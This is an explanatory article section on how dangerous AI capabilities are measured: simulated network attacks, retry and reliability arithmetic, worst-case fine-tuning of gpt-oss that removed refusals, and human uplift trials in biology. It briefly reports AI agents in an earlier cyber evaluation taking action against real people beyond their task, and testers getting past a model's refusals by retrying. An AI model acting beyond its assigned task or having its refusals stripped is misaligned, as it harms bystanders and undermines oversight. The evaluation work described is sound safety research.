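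A few LABBench2 tasks have no answer key. In 14 of them, the model must plan how to join pieces of DNA, including the materials and every step, and software simulates the plan to check whether it would produce the requested result. Any plan that works counts, so the model can't pass by using exam shortcuts. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that even these tasks leave out physical experiments, unclear goals and revision over days or weeks.

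### A network to break into

Hacking is easier to test from beginning to end, because the target can be simulated on ordinary computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Software records each step completed, so AISI can report partial progress as well as complete attacks.

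In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

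AISI had also planted the weaknesses needed to attack The Last Ones. Its harder successor, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. The model must recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the company's research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

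These results overstate the danger in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though they had no login. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network's machines had automated protection, but no human or AI responded to the intrusion. The results are still much better evidence of hacking skill than any score on WMDP's cyber questions, which a model can answer without accessing a network.

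### Thirty-two steps in a row

The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor was hard to predict from their scores on separate tasks. The security company Irregular tested both on individual challenges, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-6 Astra 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94% on simulated network attacks, 100% and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% and 51% on avoiding detection. The tasks and test conditions differ from AISI's, so these percentages can't be used to predict the result on Zero Energy. But a modest difference on single tasks can become a large one on a long attack.

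If a task has $n$ steps, each of which succeeds with probability $r$ independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$P = r^n.$$

A model that is 95% reliable at each of 32 steps finishes the task $0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$ of the time. At 99%, it finishes about 72% of the time ($0.99^{32} \approx 0.725$). On a set of 100 separate questions, the same improvement would raise the average score by only four points, which is less than two standard errors of the difference between the two scores. A developer comparing question averages could easily dismiss this change as noise, even though it nearly quadruples the chance of completing the task.

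Retries change the result considerably. If a model can try each failed step once more, with the same chance of success, its reliability per step becomes $1 - (1-r)^2$. It might instead have to start the whole task again. The chances of finishing are then:

| Reliability per step | One run, no retries | One run, one retry per step | At least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% | 0.8% |
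| 90% | 3% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 88% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

When steps are unreliable, retrying a failed step helps far more than starting over, but only if the model notices the failure and the failure does no lasting harm. A wrong password is usually harmless, unlike an alarm that alerts the security team or a contaminated culture that someone discovers two weeks later.

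Real steps are also seldom independent. An early mistake may spoil everything that follows, which makes success rarer than the formula predicts. Success can also be more common than predicted, because a model may understand the network in one run and do well at every step, then fail at every step in another. In the extreme case, where 95% of runs succeed at all 32 steps and the rest succeed at none, the average per step and the chance of finishing are both 95%. The worst case for an attacker is a single impossible step. A model that always succeeds at 31 steps and never at the remaining one averages 97% but never finishes. This supports the argument that removing one indispensable fact can disable a skill, provided nobody else supplies it.

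AISI's results fit a simple chain reasonably well. Suppose that every step of The Last Ones is equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure. The expected number of completed steps is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32} r^i.$$

An average of 16 steps, like Opus 4.6's, corresponds to a reliability of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 corresponds to about 97.6%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would finish about 21% of runs and Mythos Preview about 46%. They actually finished none of ten and three of ten, somewhat fewer than predicted, perhaps because the later steps are harder. This calculation is crude, but it shows that the two differ only slightly in reliability per step.

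Irregular describes the same problem in *CyScenarioBench*, where models that do well on individual tasks often fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing only single tasks underestimates the risk. But if single-task tests miss these failures, their scores should overestimate what a model can do on its own.

### Tools, attempts and time

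On WMDP, a model answers each question in one pass, without tools, while an attacker has a web browser, a terminal and as much time as the budget allows. Low scores on hard tasks may therefore reflect the test's limits. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured this by giving models far more tokens than usual and letting them submit repeated answers.

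On 71 capture-the-flag tasks (contained hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find), all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI normally caps such tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. With that cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the model also succeeded on every attempt at the sixth. A tester who saw only the capped result might have thought the model lacked a skill that the sixth task needed.

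Extra effort doesn't always help. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token limit made almost no difference on a set of difficult medical conversations. Feedback can matter more than the token limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its success rate by 9.3 percentage points without feedback on its earlier answers, and by 25.2 when the software marked each one right or wrong. A hacker would realistically get this kind of feedback, since trying a stolen password shows whether it works. Someone growing a virus may wait days for feedback and find it hard to interpret, so a biology test that gives instant feedback could overstate what a model can do.

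The number of attempts should also match the threat. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses can make that many attempts because nobody is watching, but an attacker on a live network probably can't, since each failure may raise an alarm. The same model can therefore be capable enough for the first purpose while effectively lacking the capability for the second.

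### Training for the worst case

Giving a model more time and tools doesn't change its weights. OpenAI tested the effect of changing them before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and over a million dollars to spend on computing, who could continue training an existing model but couldn't build one from scratch.

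The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. One stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they added practice with a web browser and a mixture of expert data, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. To improve the model's protocol debugging, they had OpenAI's o3 plant errors in protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. Unlike a recovery test, worst-case fine-tuning measures how capable the model can become by any means, and doesn't distinguish knowledge it already had from knowledge it gained in training.

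One of their biology tests, Gryphon Free Response, requires long written answers. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the training it beat the human experts. A tester who took the zero as a measure of skill would have missed a very strong ability. On protocol debugging, the model remained below the expert baseline even after training on data made for the purpose. This is much better evidence of a weakness than the first score alone, because OpenAI had tried hard to correct it.

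Worst-case fine-tuning estimates a model's upper limit, but the highest score a tester reaches is only a lower bound on that limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was small and incomplete and their tools were simple. They also didn't run the experiment that a claim of removal needs, which is to put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They say that doing so might have raised the scores further.

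The hacking half of the study was less successful. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and its score on professional-level ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate. On five simulated networks, every model they tested, including o3, scored 0% unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from running slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

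AISI had a similar difficulty with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On single hacking tasks it was about as good as Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones it did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the record of a run doesn't show whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A test of unlearning would have the same problem, because a method that makes a model less capable overall will also make it fail at long attacks. The remedy is to add a harmless task of similar length, such as repairing a large piece of software, to check general ability, as MMLU does alongside WMDP.

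### Tasks before and after removal

No published study seems to have compared a model's question scores with its success at tasks before and after unlearning or filtering. The nearest evidence is a small comparison by Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several other biology datasets, but it had not halved the biology data for its model o4-mini. After both models were similarly trained not to refuse requests, they performed about equally well on general and biology benchmarks, so the halving had no visible effect.

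This is weak evidence about removal. The two models differ in more than their biology data, and halving that data still leaves a lot to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which left a much more lasting gap in knowledge, discarded every document it flagged. But the result is still a reason not to assume that a developer who filtered out only some biology data has weakened the skill.

A proper comparison would test the model before and after removal on WMDP, on a task such as finding the error in a protocol, and on a harmless task of similar difficulty as a control. If the WMDP score fell to chance but the model could still find the errors, the skill would not depend on the removed material. If the model failed at both WMDP and finding errors but did as well as before on the harmless task, that would support the choice of material to remove, and the tester could then try to restore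 the skill by fine-tuning.

One obstacle is that much of the research on removal uses small models, such as Zephyr-7B, with around 7 billion weights. Even the far larger gpt-oss-120b couldn't finish a simulated network attack without hints, and a model that scores zero before removal can't show a decline afterwards. Researchers would need stronger models, or tasks that a small model can at least begin, with credit for partial completion.

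### What the tests cost and leave out

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Running the test is cheaper than building it, and the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. But testers make few runs, so the results are imprecise. Three successes in ten attempts fit a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, which could therefore be partly luck.

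Secrecy is harder to avoid than with an exam. If a developer publishes a working attack, people can misuse it and models can train on it, but if the attack stays private, outsiders can't check it for flaws. A realistic test can also be dangerous to run. In an earlier AISI cyber evaluation, agents with internet access took action against real people, which wasn't part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter control of internet access among the changes AISI made before resuming. The Zero Energy runs took place without internet access, which was sensible but removed a tool that an attacker would have.

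Each task also covers only a small part of a subject. Zero Energy is a small network without cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' systems. AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the equipment, so the failure was almost no evidence about the industrial skill. A developer who had tried to remove that skill could have mistaken the failure for success.

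Task-based tests can't rule out suppression either. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved working out how a program operates, and AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Retrying would not overcome subtler forms of suppression. A model treated with RMU might produce gibberish as soon as a protocol names a virus, and so miss the planted error even if it still had the knowledge to find it. To tell whether the skill had gone, a tester would have to apply the recovery methods used on WMDP, such as fine-tuning on harmless biology, and then give the model the protocol again.

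## How would a study of the help given to people differ?

A task-based test measures what a model can do by itself. Developers mostly worry about a person who gets help from a model and then does the work, and that person also has hands, some judgement and an internet connection. A study of uplift gives people a task and measures how much better they do with the model than without it. In symbols,

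$$U = P(\text{success} \mid \text{alternative and model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{alternative}),$$

where the alternative is whatever people would otherwise use, usually the internet. Many papers report the ratio of the two probabilities, or of two average scores, and call that uplift as well. The word implies improvement, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label partly because the evidence doesn't always show any. Uplift can be negative, for instance when a confident wrong answer costs somebody a week.

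### Who gets help, with what, and compared with what

The same model can give a lot of uplift or none, depending on who uses it and what other help they have. Suppose 10% of beginners with a shelf of cookbooks can rescue a failed loaf, and 40% can if they also have a model (all the baking figures are invented). The uplift is 30 percentage points. Professional bakers might go from 90% to 95%, an uplift of only 5 points. If the beginners could already phone an experienced baker, the model might add nothing.

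Ratios and differences can also give different impressions. Increases in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 10% to 40% are both fourfold, but the first is 0.3 percentage points and the second is 30. The smaller increase could still matter if many people try, since 10,000 attempts would produce about 30 extra successes. Ratios of scores are also limited by the maximum score, so if people without the model average 40% of the marks, the ratio can't exceed 2.5.

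Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative. This is sensible, but what is available on the internet keeps changing. If people can download a capable unrestricted model for free, a realistic comparison has to include it. The measured uplift of every other model then shrinks, even though people are no less able to cause harm.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

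Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial in a physical biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For the second group, the team blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries in search results.

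Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks, which together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus used doesn't cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

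Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which was the main outcome. Participants had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce the virus. The results were:

| Task | With AI models | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three) | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
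| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

(For four of the single tasks, the success rates follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.)

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI models and five without. None of the differences between the groups is statistically significant, though the difference in cell culture comes close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, however, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which is a significant difference by the usual test. Hong and colleagues did not correct for making several comparisons, so this one favourable result is suggestive at best. The AI group also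 succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility that AI help reduces success. They also divided the later four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. It therefore seems fairly likely that AI helps people get started, but whether it helps them finish remains uncertain.

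Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The interval for the core sequence rules out a gain that large, but not a gain of 6.9 points, which would roughly double the internet group's 6.6%. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect they expected but weak evidence against a modest one.

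The successes also came from a small group of people. Only participants who had succeeded at cell culture could try to produce the virus. If success at cloning and at virus production had been unrelated, about 2% of the internet group would have managed both (18.4% × 11.8%), but 6.6% did. Scores on a test of reasoning with shapes predicted success at cell culture. An attacker is more likely to resemble this able minority than the average participant, and nine finishers are too few to measure how much a model helps such people.

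The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the work began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, which leaves little room for a funder's preferences to affect the main result.

### Trials at a computer

Effects look much larger when the task is to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several AI models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two accuracies is nearer 3.5.

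On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% with AI models and 5.1% without. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22.2%. On a set about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with AI. These are strong results. But ten people answered most of the written questions, alternating between the two conditions, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A few participants also found that some questions from two public sets were posted online.

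The exception was a long virology design task, on which participants without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper the task was based on, and they suspect this changed the task from finding the right source to interpreting it. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the models did not have the paper, some of them refused to help, and the team had accidentally left out part of the instructions for participants.

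Anthropic's planning trials use a third kind of outcome, the marks given to a written plan. In one trial, described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, lists ratios of marks with Claude to marks without it. They are 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, without a test of statistical significance. With so few people, one unusually good or bad planner can change such a ratio noticeably. A plan with two and a half times the marks may also contain an error that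 would make it fail.

Later cards, the safety reports that accompany Anthropic's models, include similar trials. In one trial for Claude Mythos Preview, participants write a virology protocol. *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's card, reports that people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. The averages were 6.6 for the earlier Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. It would be odd if Opus 4.6 really caused one more critical error than its predecessor, so differences of about one error may come from chance or from who took part. In a separate trial on catastrophic scenarios, the judges found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

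Most other trials have been too small to give a clear result. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* includes RAND's 2024 study, in which 15 teams planned attacks with or without an AI model and showed no significant difference, and an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with ten people, found a trend in favour of AI that was too weak to be conclusive. It recommends that future trials focus more on how a model helps and less on statistical significance. That makes sense for a pilot, because a record of what ten people asked and did can show details that are lost in an average.

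### Why good answers may not help at the bench

For a model's knowledge to produce a working experiment, the person has to ask the right question, the model has to answer it correctly, and the person has to recognise the answer as useful and carry it out. Suppose the chances of the three human parts are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5. If the model answers correctly half the time, a step succeeds with probability

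$$0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.14.$$

If a better model answers correctly 90% of the time, this rises to about 0.25, so a 40-point gain on the exam leads to an 11-point gain in the lab.

Exam questions don't test whether a person can ask a model the right things. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write these questions in the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that novices get much less from a model than it can provide, even on tasks with no laboratory work. On a set of molecular biology questions, AI models by themselves scored 49.2%, while novices who could consult them scored 25.3%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, so involving a novice doesn't always lower the score.

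Cloning requires exact DNA sequences and matching materials, and in the laboratory the models often got both wrong. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to request the correct ones.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique and the look of healthy cells are easier to learn by watching. Between the second and the last week, people with AI models came to find them less useful, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

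Poor use of the models may explain part of the result. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although a photograph of dying cells would be an obvious thing to upload. But people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so the trial offers no direct evidence that more use would have changed the outcome. Practice in using the models well might have changed it, but the trial does not show whether it would.

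### The trial that a removal claim needs

An ordinary uplift trial has two groups, one with the model and one without. This is enough to find out whether a model helps, but a developer who claims to have removed a restricted capability is making a claim about two versions of a model. Testing it takes three groups, which trial designers call arms:

- the internet alone, with success rate $p_I$
- the internet and the original model, with success rate $p_O$
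- the internet and the restricted model, with success rate $p_R$.

The original model's uplift is $p_O - p_I$, and the uplift that remains after the restriction is $p_R - p_I$. The share of the help that the restriction took away is

$$\frac{p_O - p_R}{p_O - p_I}.$$

With invented success rates, the possible results include these:

| Internet alone | Original model | Restricted model | What it would suggest |
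|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 5% | The restriction took away the help |
| 5% | 15% | 14% | Nearly all the help survived |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | The original gave no help, so there was nothing to remove |
| 5% | 15% | 2% | The restricted model misleads its users |

The third row shows why the trial has to include the original model. A developer who tested only the restricted model against the internet would see 5% for both and might credit the restriction, even though no version of the model helps with that task. If the trial by Hong and colleagues had tested a restricted model, its main result would have looked like evidence that the restriction worked.

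The second row could occur even if the model's WMDP score had fallen to chance, because a filtered model can still use facts that somebody looks up online and puts in the prompt. Suppose a model has lost all its knowledge of yeast, and a beginner wants to know why their dough won't rise. The beginner looks up the temperature at which yeast dies, pastes the page into the chat and describes what they did, which included using water straight from the kettle. The model can still infer that the water was too hot. The beginner needed both the page and the model's reasoning to find the mistake, and with both does as well as with the original model.

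This only works if the person can find the right page. A novice may not know that the relevant paper exists, and a model without the facts can't name it. An expert could probably find it. A restriction might take most of the help away from novices and almost none from experts, so the trial should report the two groups separately. It should also state whether the model can search the web, since a model that finds the papers itself removes the novice's main difficulty.

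The outcome in the fourth row is possible because restricted models sometimes invent answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible wrong answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. That may be true of an attacker, but a medical student with an honest question would get the same wrong answers, so a developer could hardly count this outcome as a full success.

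In the usual two-arm trial, participants know whether they have an AI model, which can affect how hard they try. A three-arm trial partly avoids this problem, because participants in the two model arms would see the same chat window and needn't know which version they had. This would fail with a model that produces gibberish whenever a virus comes up, as one treated with RMU may, but it could work with a filtered one.

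No published trial seems to have compared people using an original model with people using an unlearned or filtered version of it. The nearest is a 2024 trial by Anthropic, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* includes in its comparison. The trial had three arms, 30 experts and two versions of Claude 3, one with its normal safeguards and one trained only to be helpful. It found no significant uplift. The two versions differed in willingness to help and presumably had much the same knowledge, so even a clear result would have been about refusal training. Only a huge effect would have been statistically significant. If the arms were equal in size, each had ten people, and even five successes against one would not have been significant by the standard exact test.

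### How many people it would take

Suppose that 15% of people succeed with the original model and 5% with the restricted one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each arm needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[0.15 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.95\right]}{(0.15 - 0.05)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.175}{0.01} \approx 137$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Three arms need about 411 people, compared with the 153 in the trial by Hong and colleagues. If success is as rare as it was there, the numbers get much worse. Detecting a fall from 6% to 3% would take about 745 people per arm.

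This calculation covers only the claim that the restricted model helps *less* than the original. The claim that it gives no help is harder to support, because it requires showing that $p_R$ and $p_I$ are nearly equal, and a small trial that finds no difference doesn't show that. The developer has to choose a margin in advance and then show that the remaining uplift is below it. If the true success rate is 5% in both arms and the margin is 5 points, then 95% confidence and an 80% chance of passing require

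$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05^2} \approx 235$$

people per arm. Even then, a model that nearly doubled the success rate would be within the margin. Halving the margin to 2.5 points multiplies the number by four, to about 940.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than these figures suggest. In lessons published by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), a co-author of the trial puts its cost at $1.9 million and says that most of this was fixed. A trial with 411 participants would cost about $5.1 million if cost grew in proportion to their number, so the real figure should be lower. The co-author considers skilled staff scarcer than money. Four people took more than a year to run the trial.

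A computer-based version would cost far less because its effects are much larger and can be detected with fewer participants. If the restriction brought novices on the Virology Capabilities Test from 27.7% back down to 5.1%, about 38 answers per arm would be enough to detect the drop, provided the answers were independent. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the trial would need more of them, but a few dozen people could still be enough. The trial would show whether the restricted model still helps people answer practical questions when they have the internet. Answering such questions falls well short of succeeding in a laboratory, but the result would be better evidence about help than any published score of an unlearned model tested on its own.

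### Problems that more participants would not solve

No ethics board would let volunteers make a dangerous virus, so Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. This creates a further problem for testing a removal claim, because the developer has removed knowledge about dangerous agents, while the trial tests work with safe ones. If the restricted model still has all its knowledge of the safe virus, it will help volunteers as much as the original model does, and the trial will not detect the removal.

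A developer could get around this by applying the same method to a harmless technique. It could filter out or unlearn everything about growing a particular food yeast, for example, and then run the three arms on that. The result would show whether removing facts in this way takes away help when people have the internet. Applying the result to dangerous biology would still require assuming that the two cases are alike, but experts could examine that assumption openly.

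Keeping AI out of the internet arm is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that people may use chatbots at home after a session. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI tools, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. AI use in the internet group makes uplift look smaller, which favours a developer who hopes to find none. Weak incentives can have the same effect if participants with a good model don't bother to use it fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks authors to state how large an effect their trial could have detected, which would at least stop readers from taking false reassurance from a small trial.

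New models also come out faster than anyone can test them with people. METR counts four new frontier models that came out during the trial. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, and by September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covered Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, several generations after the Opus 4 that participants had used. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. METR proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each model can be trusted.

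According to the post, this schedule works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards after a trial has a worrying result. For a model with published weights, the trial would have to come before release.

### What developers and the EU ask for

Developers often state their limits in terms of uplift, even when most of their evidence is of another kind. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos 5, for trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. The pair would suit a three-arm trial of blocking, but it wouldn't test removal, because both forms are the same model.

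Which trial is relevant depends on how the threshold is worded. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be whether a model could significantly help threat actors. In version 3.3 of its policy, it is whether the model can stand in for scarce human expertise. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy. A natural test of the old threshold was to compare people with and without the model, while the new one requires comparing the model with a leading specialist. A trial with novices provides little evidence either way about that comparison.

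Few developers have published trials with people. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported one for the models under review. Since then, the cards for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 have each listed an uplift trial beside automated tests such as LAB-Bench. Using both is reasonable, since automated tests are quick enough to run on every model, but trials with people are needed to show what their scores mean for a user.

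In the European Union, the main guidance is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, but the Commission says this chapter concerns only the few that provide the most advanced models. The chapter requires state-of-the-art evaluations of each serious risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists benchmarks, red teaming (experts trying to draw out dangerous behaviour) and human uplift studies as examples of such evaluations. A question set is therefore acceptable as one kind of evidence, and the code doesn't require a trial with people in every case.

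The code is stricter about how testers run an evaluation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes the relevant appendix, which requires signatories to minimise "under-elicitation", meaning low results that occur because testers didn't draw out the model's full ability. Testers' methods must match what likely misusers could do, such as using extra computing time, tools and fine-tuning. A developer who reported only a chance-level WMDP score, with no tools and no attempt at retraining, would struggle to argue that this was enough.
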